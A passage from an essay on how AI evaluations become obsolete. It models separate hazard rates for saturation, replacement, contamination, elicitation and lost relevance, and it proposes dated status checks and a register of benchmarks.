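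The model also treats every failure as final, but an evaluation with an outdated protocol works again after a re-run and can fail in the same way a year later. Medical researchers use models with several states for such cases. *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients* describes one with an initial state, a temporary state for illness and a final state such as death. For evaluations, the states could be "useful", "needs a new protocol" and "needs replacing", and an evaluation could return from the second to the first.

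If evaluators can always repair an elicitation failure, and the other hazards stay the same during repairs, the hazard of permanent failure is 0.70 in portfolio A and 0.30 in portfolio B. The median time to permanent failure is then 12 months in A and 28 months in B, although both have the same turnover rate.

When failures can be repaired, the speed of repair also matters. Leaving permanent failures aside, an evaluation with an elicitation hazard of 0.50 fails after two years of use on average. It is useful about 96% of the time if a re-run takes a month, but 67% of the time if a re-run takes a year, perhaps because nobody has a budget for it. An organisation with portfolio B might gain more from a standing budget for re-runs than from better questions.

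A constant hazard is also a simplification, because it implies that an evaluation that has worked for five years is as likely to become obsolete in the next year as a new one. A test is unlikely to saturate in its first month if the best model scores 5%, but it might if the best model scores 85%. The hazard of saturation should therefore depend at least as much on the room left for improvement as on the test's age.

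### What to report instead

A more useful report would give a separate hazard rate for each cause of obsolescence, and would state what counts as failure, what unit is being counted, which models were tested and what the evaluation was used for. An invented entry could read, "This rate covers saturation in fixed sets of public coding items used to rank frontier models. A set counts as saturated if the first- and fifth-ranked models do not differ significantly at two quarterly checks in a row, and the best score is within 5 points of the estimated maximum. Twelve sets became saturated in 40 years of combined use, a hazard rate of 0.30 per year."

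Such entries need an error range, which would currently be wide. If failures are independent, 12 failures in 40 years are consistent with a hazard of about 0.16 to 0.52. For lost relevance, a hazard of 0.05 would yield about two failures in the same 40 years, giving a range of 0.006 to 0.18. These ranges are too narrow if one strong model saturates several benchmarks at once, because those failures are not independent.

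A turnover rate describes a group of evaluations, but a user also needs to know whether a particular one still works, which calls for dated status checks. Garner and colleagues developed a comparable scheme for systematic reviews. Its users ask whether the review's question is still current and whether its methods were valid. They then look for new studies or methods that would change the findings or their credibility, and publish their decision as an "update status" with the reason. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* describes a programme that assigned updating priorities to 24 reviews between June 2011 and November 2012.

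For an AI evaluation, a status entry would contain the date, the use, the models tested and a result for each of the five causes. It should distinguish "checked and found sound" from "not checked", because users may otherwise assume there is no contamination when nobody has checked for it. Evaluators could run a check every three or six months and after every major model release, since evaluations tend to fail when models' abilities jump.

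Parts of this already exist. The weighting in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* uses a rolling time window, so it continuously checks for loss of separation. According to the paper, it should also catch contamination, but this is doubtful because a leak that benefits only one developer can widen the gaps between the top models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tracks a simpler measure, the standard deviation of scores among models released around the same time, for 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025.

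*Benchmark Health Index* comes closer to separating the causes, with an overall score that readers can break down into saturation, weak adoption and reduced discrimination. In a test, benchmarks widely considered saturated scored 0.225 on average, and those in active use at the frontier scored 0.605. But the "saturated" group also included benchmarks that had lost their value through leaks or stronger successors, so the comparison shows only that the index can distinguish benchmarks that have lost their value from those that are still useful, not whether it correctly identifies why they lost it.

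The data for estimating separate hazards are very uneven.

| Cause | Data needed | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Repeated scores of the best models under one protocol, and an estimate of the attainable maximum | Many leaderboards, often out of date, and few estimates of the maximum |
| Replacement | Dated records of which evaluations people use, and models scored on both old and new tests | Benchmark mentions in 61 developer reports, collected by Akhtar and colleagues |
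| Contamination | Fresh matched items and unexposed reference models at several dates | One-off comparisons such as GSM1k |
| Better elicitation | The same models re-run under standard and improved protocols at several dates | A few studies, mostly on recent models |
| Lost relevance | Scores and real-world outcomes for successive generations of models | Hardly any repeated measurements |

Akhtar and colleagues themselves call for continuous leaderboard data. The most important thing missing is a register that lists evaluations from the day of release, including those that never become popular, and records when and why each one fails. Researchers cannot fully reconstruct such a register from today's well-known benchmarks, because many tests that failed early left hardly any results.
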